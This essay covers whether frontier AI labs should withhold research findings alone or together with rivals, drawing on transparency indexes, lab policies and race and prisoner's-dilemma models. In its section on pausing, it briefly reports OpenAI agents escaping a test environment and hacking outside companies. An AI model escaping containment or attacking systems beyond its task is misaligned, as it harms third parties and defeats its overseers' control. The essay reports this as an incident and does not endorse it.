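# Restricting AI research disclosure: frontier labs acting alone or together

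## What frontier labs keep back, alone and together

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies sell products but also do research, and for years some of them made much of it public through papers, technical reports, code and talks. Research disclosure means making findings known outside the lab by any of these routes, and restriction means withholding findings, delaying them or releasing less detail. Frontier labs restrict more than they used to, partly to protect their business and partly, they say, to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading.

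A lab that restricts disclosure for safety reasons controls only its own findings. If it is one of the more careful labs, restricting could mainly help less careful competitors, for instance because researchers who want to publish leave to work for them. So people who take the danger seriously still disagree about whether a lab should restrict alone, only together with its rivals, or not at all. Restricting together is also hard, because the labs would have to trust one another or a government would have to hold them to the agreement, and competition law limits what rivals may agree.

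### What there is to disclose

A lab can disclose at least five kinds of information. Training methods include a model's architecture, data, training stages and code. Capability results describe what the model can do. Safety findings cover the risks the lab tested for, what it did about them and how well that worked. Vulnerabilities are specific weaknesses in an AI model or ordinary software that an attacker could exploit. Weights are the numbers in a model that are set during training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model without asking the lab.

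Research disclosure covers the first four. Releasing weights is a separate decision, since a company can release them while explaining very little about how it produced them. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, but scored only 32 and 26 out of 100 for transparency in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers. Withholding a paper also differs from pausing the work, because a lab can withhold a paper about a new technique and still use the technique in its next model.

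Labs often disclose one kind of finding while withholding another. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it immediately announced that the model beat competitors on industry benchmarks. The safety findings came three weeks later with a six-page model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model. Google had promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

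### Four forms of restriction

Restriction also varies by who decides on it.

- Unilateral restriction is a lab's own decision, with no understanding between it and its rivals. Google DeepMind's 2025 rule that some of its papers must wait six months is an example.
- Parallel restriction happens when several labs restrict at about the same time, each by its own decision. In the 2025 Transparency Index six of the thirteen developers, OpenAI, Google and xAI among them, scored nothing at all for basic information about their main model, such as its size and architecture. Each had its own reasons to keep quiet, and no agreement need lie behind it.
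- Coordinated restriction is restriction that two or more labs have agreed on, openly or tacitly. Two labs that promised each other to hold back a training technique for a year would be doing this.
- Government-backed restriction is restriction that a state requests, brokers or requires, as when an agency asks a lab to keep a software flaw quiet until the vendor has fixed it.

Parallel and tacitly coordinated restriction are the hardest to tell apart from outside, because in both cases an observer sees only that several labs are disclosing less.

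### From the OpenAI charter to GPT-4

OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 as a nonprofit that would "freely collaborate" with others. In its 2018 charter, a statement of the principles it meant to follow, OpenAI said it published most of its AI research at that point. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. OpenAI gave no commercial reason in that passage for publishing less. It also distinguished research that might be dangerous to spread from research that helps everyone be careful, a distinction many later arguments depend on.

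Five years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which accompanied its new flagship model, cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as grounds for leaving out the architecture (including model size), hardware, amount of computation, dataset construction and training method. These details are most of what another lab would need to build the same model.

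OpenAI disclosed much more elsewhere in the same document. It published GPT-4's scores on dozens of exams, including a simulated bar exam on which the model scored around the top 10% of test takers, and added a long account of risks and the steps taken to reduce them. It also described how it had forecast the model's final loss (a measure of prediction error) by fitting a curve to much smaller training runs. But the graph of that forecast sets GPT-4's training computation to 1 and plots the smaller runs' computation relative to it, so readers can see that the forecast worked but not how much computation GPT-4 took.

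The day after the announcement, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding details, though he expected that to change as models grew more powerful. The interview, published in Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, also raised legal risk as a third possible motive. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, some of it probably under copyright, and a company that describes its dataset may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

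Sutskever also said that OpenAI had been "wrong" to be open in the past. The question was about sharing research, but his answer was about open-sourcing powerful AI, which would ordinarily include the weights. The two are easy to confuse, and a good argument for withholding weights does not necessarily justify withholding a paper on safety testing.

OpenAI's leaders have since disagreed about this. At the end of January 2025, after DeepSeek's success had shaken the industry, a Reddit user asked the chief executive, Sam Altman, whether OpenAI would consider publishing its research. Altman favoured the idea and said the company was "on the wrong side of history" on openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI scored zero on basic model information in that December's Transparency Index, which suggests that the remark changed little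 for the company's flagship model.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google DeepMind had more of a scientific reputation to lose. Google researchers published the 2017 paper on the Transformer, the architecture used in today's language models, and DeepMind became known for public breakthroughs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. On April 1, 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened its publishing rules. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

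The best-known rule is an embargo, a fixed delay between finishing a piece of research and publishing it. DeepMind set the delay at six months for papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) that it considered "strategic". Researchers also needed several approvals before publishing anything, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). DeepMind also refused to let staff publish certain papers, including ones with sensitive details of the Gemini models, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

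Staff said DeepMind withheld research mostly because it did not want rivals to profit from its work. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one current researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper for general use now. Reputation was also a factor. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

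DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) sets this reply beside the lab's later loss of staff. The reply is compatible with everything the scientists described, but all the detail comes from one newspaper's interviews, and people who talk to reporters about their employer's publication rules probably dislike those rules. The evidence that the embargo exists looks strong. It is much less clear how many papers it has applied to, and how often DeepMind's reviewers raised a safety concern rather than a commercial one.

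### How closed the labs are

The broadest recent count of AI companies' papers is a preprint (a paper not yet peer-reviewed) posted on bioRxiv in July 2026 by John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and colleagues. They took all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that had existed between 1998 and 2025, and searched for publications in which someone from the company had a leading role. They found 2,077, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had no such publications.

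Among the companies studied, the top 5% accounted for over 90% of the citations to published research, and OpenAI alone for nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, only eight of roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. These figures appear in 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper"), a Chinese-language news report on the study.

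Ioannidis and colleagues did not track blog posts or technical reports, where many AI companies now put their findings. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, responded that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results and build on them. Most of the 317 firms are also nowhere near the frontier, and the study counts only private companies, so it leaves out Google DeepMind, which belongs to a listed one. A company with no papers may also have done no research worth publishing. The study is therefore good evidence that publishing is rare and concentrated among AI companies, but weak evidence that frontier labs in particular have become less open.

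The Transparency Index addresses that question more directly, because its researchers score named developers every year and count any public document. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), checked thirteen companies against 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 but slightly above the 37 of 2023. Of the companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

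Only part of the 17-point drop reflects new secrecy. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025, making several of them stricter, and added new companies, two of which tied for last place. Many indicators also have little to do with research, such as those for disclosing water use or whistleblower protections. But AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, did not publish the computation and energy behind its model in 2025, as it had in 2024. And only 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% the year before.

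Companies tended to report evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. They were most secretive about training data and computation. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it promoted. The labs have mostly kept announcing results but have cut back on what others would need to reproduce or check them.

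Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. They are the five companies in it that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If that is right, it roughly describes how companies come to restrict disclosure in parallel without anyone proposing it.

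### Why motives are hard to read

A training technique that makes models much stronger is the finding rivals would most like to have, and also the one a safety-minded lab would least like to see spread. A lab therefore has both commercial and safety reasons to keep it secret, and outsiders can't tell from the secrecy alone which motive is behind it.

A lab that restricts publication for safety should still publish its safety findings, as OpenAI's charter proposed, even when they are unflattering, whereas a lab protecting its business has reason to withhold any unflattering result, whether or not anyone could misuse it. By that test the DeepMind rules, as staff described them, look mainly commercial, since a paper showing Gemini behind a competitor wouldn't help someone planning an attack. The six-month delay also looks commercial, because a six-month head start is a large advantage in this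 market, while a dangerous method is usually just as dangerous six months later unless someone has built a defence in the meantime. The papers on weaknesses in OpenAI's models are harder to classify, because withholding details of a vulnerability that can still be exploited can be responsible.

Outsiders can rarely apply the test, because they don't know what the lab withheld. They know some of what DeepMind withheld only because scientists talked. A lab's reasons can also change while its policy stays the same. By Sutskever's account, OpenAI withheld details from the GPT-4 report mostly because of competition in 2023, but safety would later become the main reason.

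One way around this is to let someone independent see the withheld material. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 report that it planned to show further technical details to third parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. But a lab can overrule advisers it picks itself. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy. She told Vincent, however, that such decisions should not be up to individual companies, and that independent third parties should have a larger role in scrutinising the risks.

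## The case for a lab restricting disclosure on its own

A lab that wants to withhold a finding can do so immediately. It controls its own papers, does not need its rivals' consent, and makes no agreement that could be challenged under antitrust law. Labs that want to restrict disclosure together have to negotiate first, and may never agree.

The safety argument for restricting alone is that a longer lead gives the leading lab more time for safety work. When the leader publishes a method that works, the labs behind it can copy it without repeating the failed attempts. The leader usually learns less from their papers, because it already knows most of what they know. If it stops publishing, its lead (the time a rival would need to reach its present capability) should therefore grow. With a year's lead, a lab can spend several months testing or repairing a model and still be ahead, which it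 couldn't do with a lead of two weeks.

Ilya Sutskever made a version of this argument in January 2016, weeks after OpenAI was founded. He wrote to Elon Musk, a co-founder, that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup", according to emails that OpenAI later published. Sutskever worried that safe AI might be harder to build than unsafe AI, in which case sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. In the meantime he favoured sharing everything, because it helped with recruitment.

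### How openness tightens a race

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, worked the argument out in more detail in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He mostly used "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practicable. AI developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If they all publish, they have the same algorithms and differ only in computing power and data. Bostrom therefore expected openness to leave more developers close to the front in the last stages before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

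He gave the example of an advanced AI that takes six months of extra work to make controllable, when nobody can do that work until the rest of the system is finished. In a close race, a team that does this work may lose its lead to a team that skips it. Precautions that reduce performance rather than add delay raise the same problem. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer well ahead of its rivals can use it and keep its lead. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

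*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about crowding, using an economic model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. This supports Bostrom's argument only if publication lets more firms compete at the frontier, which also depends on who can afford the computing power.

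Bostrom's argument concerns the last stages, so he thought a lab might publish early and close later. Early findings would have spread by then anyway. But one of the main reasons for openness is to stop a small group from monopolising the benefits of advanced AI, and a lab that can close whenever it likes hasn't credibly promised to share anything. Bostrom also noted that opening up later may be easier than closing later, which would favour starting closed.

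A lab that has kept a finding secret can still publish it later or trade it with a rival. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of competition over risky technology, describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. A leader that has already published everything has no discoveries left to offer in such a pact.

Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least if it didn't give away too much else. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes a similar priority, a "steady stream of safety-oriented research" for the wider AI community. The most defensible way for a lab to restrict disclosure on its own is therefore to withhold training methods but keep publishing research that helps others be careful.

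Even a safety warning can help a rival. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled a lab that can warn the public about a dangerous capability without giving technical detail. Dangerous findings come more often from advanced projects, so a rival that hears the warning may infer that the lab is ahead, and speed up. More advanced labs lose the most from this, so they withhold warnings more often. But Ding also found that if a lab's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt everyone, its warnings do lower that chance, even after accounting for the rival's acceleration. The lab would be harmed by both the accident and the faster rival, so it warns only when the warning prevents more harm than it causes. This is a good reason to exempt safety findings from a policy of restricting disclosure.

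The economist Gan (2026) comes close to contradicting Bostrom in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan considered an ideal form of openness in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, so none gains by rushing. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so each bears the full danger that its own work adds. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Fully open labs would take 69 months, the same as if they chose their pace jointly.

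Gan accepts that real openness falls short of this ideal, since releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what labs publish. Bostrom's worry applies well to this partial openness, because labs share enough to stay close together but each can still win by keeping the last step to itself. A lab deciding alone also can't bring about Gan's ideal, because it can't make its rivals publish.

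### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a small mathematical model of such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

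A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety, *s*, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ, measured in capability rather than months. To win, the runner-up must set its safety lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. Above that level, the runner-up would cut corners and overtake, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety the leader can choose and stay ahead, up to the maximum of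 1. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.25 means a 75% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.5 means a 50% chance.

This part of the model supports a lab restricting disclosure alone, assuming that withholding methods increases its lead, Δ. But halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, so if withholding methods doubled both the lead and enmity, safety would not improve. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, and warn in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

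The model is better known for showing that information about capabilities increases the danger. Teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close, take less care over safety in order to win. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, the formulas give a 25% chance of disaster when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The chance is 50% when each team knows only its own capability, and about 52% when both teams know both.

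This result concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities, not about how each builds its AI, so it isn't an argument for publishing less research in general. A lab could publish all its training methods and withhold its test scores, though frontier labs have mostly done the reverse. If the result held in practice, it would count against publishing test scores, which are among the disclosures labs have been most willing to make.

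Later models make it doubtful that hiding capabilities is safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalised the original model so that the weaker side sometimes wins by luck. Rivals who learned that they were far apart competed less, so public knowledge of capabilities was less risky than private knowledge except when small leads almost settled the race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that each team in the original model chooses only once, so no team can see another slow down and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms respond to each other, and finds that hiding capabilities makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. The separate argument for withholding methods survives these results, but it assumes that a longer lead makes the race safer, which isn't always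 true. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap lowered risk when enmity was low but raised it when enmity was high.

### How much time silence gains

In an illustrative case with invented numbers, the leading lab finds a new training method that a rival could copy in three months with the paper, or in nine months without it. Withholding the paper gains the leader six months, which is also the length of the control work in Bostrom's example.

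If a third lab finds the same method and publishes it one month after the leader's discovery, the rival reads that paper and finishes at month four, so the leader gains one month from its silence rather than six. More generally, if another lab publishes at month *t*, the rival finishes at month *t* + 3 or month nine, whichever comes first. Even if the leader keeps its own secret perfectly, it gains only *t* months, up to a maximum of six. An employee who takes the method to the rival in month two shortens the lead as much as a paper published that month would.

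The example also treats one method as if it were the whole lead. A rival that lacks the method may reach the same capability another way, such as by using more computing power, in which case a six-month delay in copying adds less than six months to the lead. Withholding a series of methods that build on one another can add more to the lead than the example suggests, because a rival missing an early method may be unable to use the rest.

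### What the case needs

A lab that restricts disclosure on its own makes AI development safer only if it has a real lead, other labs are slow to make the same discoveries, few of its findings leak, and it spends the extra time on safety.

Most AI companies don't have the real lead that this case requires. A lab in fourth place that stops publishing withholds little that the top three don't already know, although it may still slow the labs behind it. A leader that slows the others could also keep them from using a risky technology at all. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deploying risky technologies, found that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up.

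How quickly other labs discover the same things probably varies a lot. Many labs may be about to find a small improvement that follows from published work, while a surprising finding could stay secret for longer. Surprising findings are therefore the most worth withholding.

Findings leak through insiders, theft and rumours. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that developers and governments may need to restrict what gets published about high-risk algorithms, and that protecting algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than protecting model weights. If a lab stops publishing but leaves its internal documents easy to steal, it mostly keeps its methods from people who wouldn't steal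 them. Even a rumour that doesn't reveal the method can change what another lab works on. By OpenAI's own account, which Ding cites, it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the leading lab use its extra time for safety, because a lead is also worth a lot of money. Labs do sometimes hold back a finished model. OpenAI said it took six months before GPT-4's release to study the model's risks and make it safer. But a lab that spends those months training a stronger model extends its lead without improving safety.

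A little experimental evidence suggests that being ahead makes people more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people repeatedly choose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but increased their risk of a setback. Across 338 participants, being ahead tended to reduce Unsafe choices and falling behind tended to increase them. The evidence is weak because the analysis was exploratory, neither preregistered hypothesis was supported, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

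The finding also suggests that a longer lead could make followers more reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this recklessness does no harm because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, a lab in second place could cause one too, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's conduct affects safety.

### Whether every lab can be the careful one

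Most people who run a frontier lab probably believe it is more careful than its rivals. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Bostrom warned that most groups will regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded whether or not they are, and that this belief could easily support rationalisations. Even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out. If each lab restricts disclosure because it trusts itself more than the others, at least some of them are wrong.

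A defender of restricting alone can reply that the argument depends less on a lab's virtue than it seems to. The teams in "Racing to the Precipice" all have the same motives, and the leader takes more precautions when it has a longer lead because a disaster would hurt it too. If every lab withheld its methods out of the same flattering belief in itself, copying would slow down, the gaps between labs would tend to widen, and whichever lab was ahead would have more room to be careful. By contrast, if every lab sped up because it trusted itself to get there first, the race would only get faster.

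The reply is good, but it assumes the leader knows how dangerous its own system is. Bostrom thought developers could more easily delude themselves about safety than about capability, because they get more objective feedback about capability. He also thought outsiders could help correct this bias, and a closed lab loses some of that help. The leader may also be ahead because it took more risks. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, winners tended to have chosen Unsafe more often than losers, as expected when Unsafe moves are faster.

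A lab that argues for restricting disclosure on its own shouldn't ask others to simply trust that it will be careful. Besides publishing its safety findings, it can say in advance how it will use the extra months and let outsiders check that it did so. An embargo like Google DeepMind's gives a lab more time but doesn't commit it to using that time carefully.

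## The case for restricting only in step with rivals

Even a lab that uses its lead as promised can't slow anyone else down. Some people conclude that a careful lab acting alone mostly changes which lab is in front, and that restraint is worthwhile only if rivals show it too. They developed this argument about pauses, in which a lab temporarily stops training stronger models. It applies only partly to publishing, because a lab that withholds a paper can continue its work.

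### The argument about pausing

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made the argument in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic's internal research institute. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. They didn't think AI had reached that point, but they reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

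Favaro and Clark thought a slowdown would probably be good if it gave society and safety research time to catch up. One lab could pause immediately, but they thought this would accomplish much less, because it "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they wanted. If a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore said only that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

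Anthropic had already rewritten its rules on similar grounds. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that the old policy set out the safety measures required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone.

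On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints it in full. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to pace that acceleration deliberately, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

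The signatories disagreed about what should happen next. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, preferred to have labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach was better than a panicked one.

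### Pausing as a prisoner's dilemma

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, stated the reasoning more precisely in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that careful AI development could be a collective action problem, where everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by defecting. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the best-known example of such a problem, the prisoner's dilemma, to the labs.

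The payoffs below are illustrative. Lab A's comes first in each pair, and higher is better.

| Pausing | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both pausing.

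Askell and colleagues listed trust among the factors that help companies cooperate, but trust alone can't solve this version of the problem. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* to A on average, and continuing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Continuing is therefore worth 1 more, even if A is certain that B will pause.

Trust matters only if a lab gains less than in the original table by continuing while its rival pauses. If that payoff fell from 4 to 2, continuing would be worth *p* + 1, and A would do better to pause whenever it thought B was more than 50% likely to pause. Anthropic's conditional statement makes sense only if its payoffs are closer to these, since a lab facing the original table would continue even after verifying that its rival had stopped. Verification could lower the payoff from continuing alone, because rivals who caught a lab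 restarting could restart too. But Favaro and Clark warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a lab that continued in secret could take the lead.

Treating the problem as a single round of choices probably makes it look worse than it is. Askell and colleagues pointed out that companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate against a rival that defects. Labs also sometimes pause alone for a short time despite competition. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. But stopping for an emergency is much easier to justify to investors than stopping for a year as a precaution.

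### Why withholding is different

The payoffs change when labs are choosing whether to publish a training method. In the next table, also illustrative, each lab has found a method and starts with 2 points. A lab that publishes loses 2 points of lead, and the other lab gains 1. The rest of the benefit goes to customers and to labs not shown in the table.

| Publishing a method | B withholds | B publishes |
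|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **A publishes** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Labs A and B each score 2 points more by withholding, whatever the other does, so each withholds without needing a promise from the other. Both prefer this outcome to both publishing.

That last result depends on how much a lab learns from its rival's paper. If each paper gave the other lab 3 points, both would get 3 by publishing and only 2 by withholding, but each would still withhold. The labs would then need an agreement to keep publishing, and could stop without one.

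Anthropic's conduct fits the table. In the same policy, it declines to commit to industry-wide safety measures on its own and says it will redact sensitive details, such as its training methods, from the risk reports it publishes. It doesn't make those redactions depend on what its rivals do.

Anthropic has also told investors why such methods are valuable. In a November 2026 video promoting its share offering, transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a lab train the same model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that would have needed 100 units of computing power needs only 25. Brown said the multipliers build on one another and give Anthropic an advantage that is hard to replicate. A company selling shares has reason to make its advantage sound durable, but any lab that keeps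 a multiplier secret can use it in every later model.

Favaro and Clark's main worry is that a pause would let less cautious labs catch up. This worry applies poorly to training methods, because withholding a method makes catching up harder.

A restriction on using a finding would be closer to a pause. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. But a follower could use the model to overtake its maker, so the rule would work only if each new leader also obeyed it. If only one lab did, the rule would mostly change who leads, as Favaro and Clark said of a pause.

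The publishing table also leaves out what a lab gains from a paper. Publishing can bring prestige, attract researchers, and persuade outside developers to build on a lab's work. Adding more than 2 points for these benefits makes publishing the better choice whatever the rival does. Labs acting alone will therefore tend to publish a finding when these benefits outweigh the competitive advantage of withholding it, and withhold it otherwise. That choice doesn't necessarily depend on how dangerous the finding is, so the labs may still need an agreement for some of the findings most worth restricting.

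### Where labs still need an agreement

Some dangerous results have little use inside the lab but would make their discoverer famous. One example might be a general way to strip the safeguards from other companies' models. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that scientists win honours and prizes for originality and for being first. A lab that stays silent may see a rival take the credit.

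Suppose two labs have the same dangerous result. A lab that publishes alone gets 3 points of credit, and if both publish, they split the credit evenly. If either lab publishes, both lose 2 points because of the danger. A lab that publishes alone therefore nets 1 point, while its silent rival nets −2. If both publish, each nets −0.5, and if both stay silent, each gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab does better by publishing whatever the other does, but when both publish they end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.

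Developers whose business depends on openness would be harder to bring into an agreement. They may gain more from outsiders using and improving their work than they lose by helping competitors. Willison (2026) reported that an open letter on open-weights models in summer 2026 praised the tradition of building on existing technologies, and noted that Anthropic hadn't signed it. Axios reported that US labs and policymakers feared a unilateral slowdown would give the lead to China, where open-weight models were catching up. An agreement among labs that already prefer secrecy wouldn't change an open developer's incentives. To change its decision, the other labs or a government would have to offer it something or make publication less attractive.

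This conflict is narrow, because an open developer could agree to withhold a few dangerous findings and still release the weights of its ordinary models. It would accept that more readily than giving up openness in general.

For safety findings, labs need the opposite kind of agreement, one that commits them to publish. Suppose a lab loses 1 point by publishing a safety finding, perhaps because the paper embarrasses it or reveals something about its methods, and the other lab gains 2. If both publish, each comes out 1 point ahead. But each would do better by reading its rival's paper and publishing nothing, so without an agreement or a strong norm, neither publishes. As labs publish less for commercial reasons, each also has less reason to share its safety work, since it can no longer expect much in return.

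Companies can share safety findings privately, but competition and legal risk discourage it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from testing models together and exchanging information, even when this would clearly help. Silence about safety also makes other agreements harder to reach, because labs that know almost nothing about each other's precautions have little reason to trust a rival's promise to pause. Askell and colleagues thought companies needed some openness about their beliefs, actions and plans to establish trust, and suggested increasing it gradually so that no company had to take a large risk at once.

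### The unilateralist's curse

Labs can release too much even when none of them wants credit or profit. In what Bostrom and colleagues called the unilateralist's curse, several people all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about whether an action would help. If any of them can take the action alone, the one with the most favourable estimate decides for the whole group.

If *N* labs each independently publish a result with probability *p*, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If five careful labs hold the same dangerous result and each has a 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that it comes out is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. To bring the overall chance down to 10%, each lab would have to cut its own to about 2%.

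One lab withholding a result only slightly reduces the chance that it gets published. If five labs each have an independent 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If one of them is certain not to publish, that falls to 34%. If one of the five is instead an open developer with a 90% chance of publishing, the chance is 93% when the other four keep their 10% chances, and 90% when none of those four will publish. An agreement that left out the open developer would therefore be nearly useless for keeping that result unpublished.

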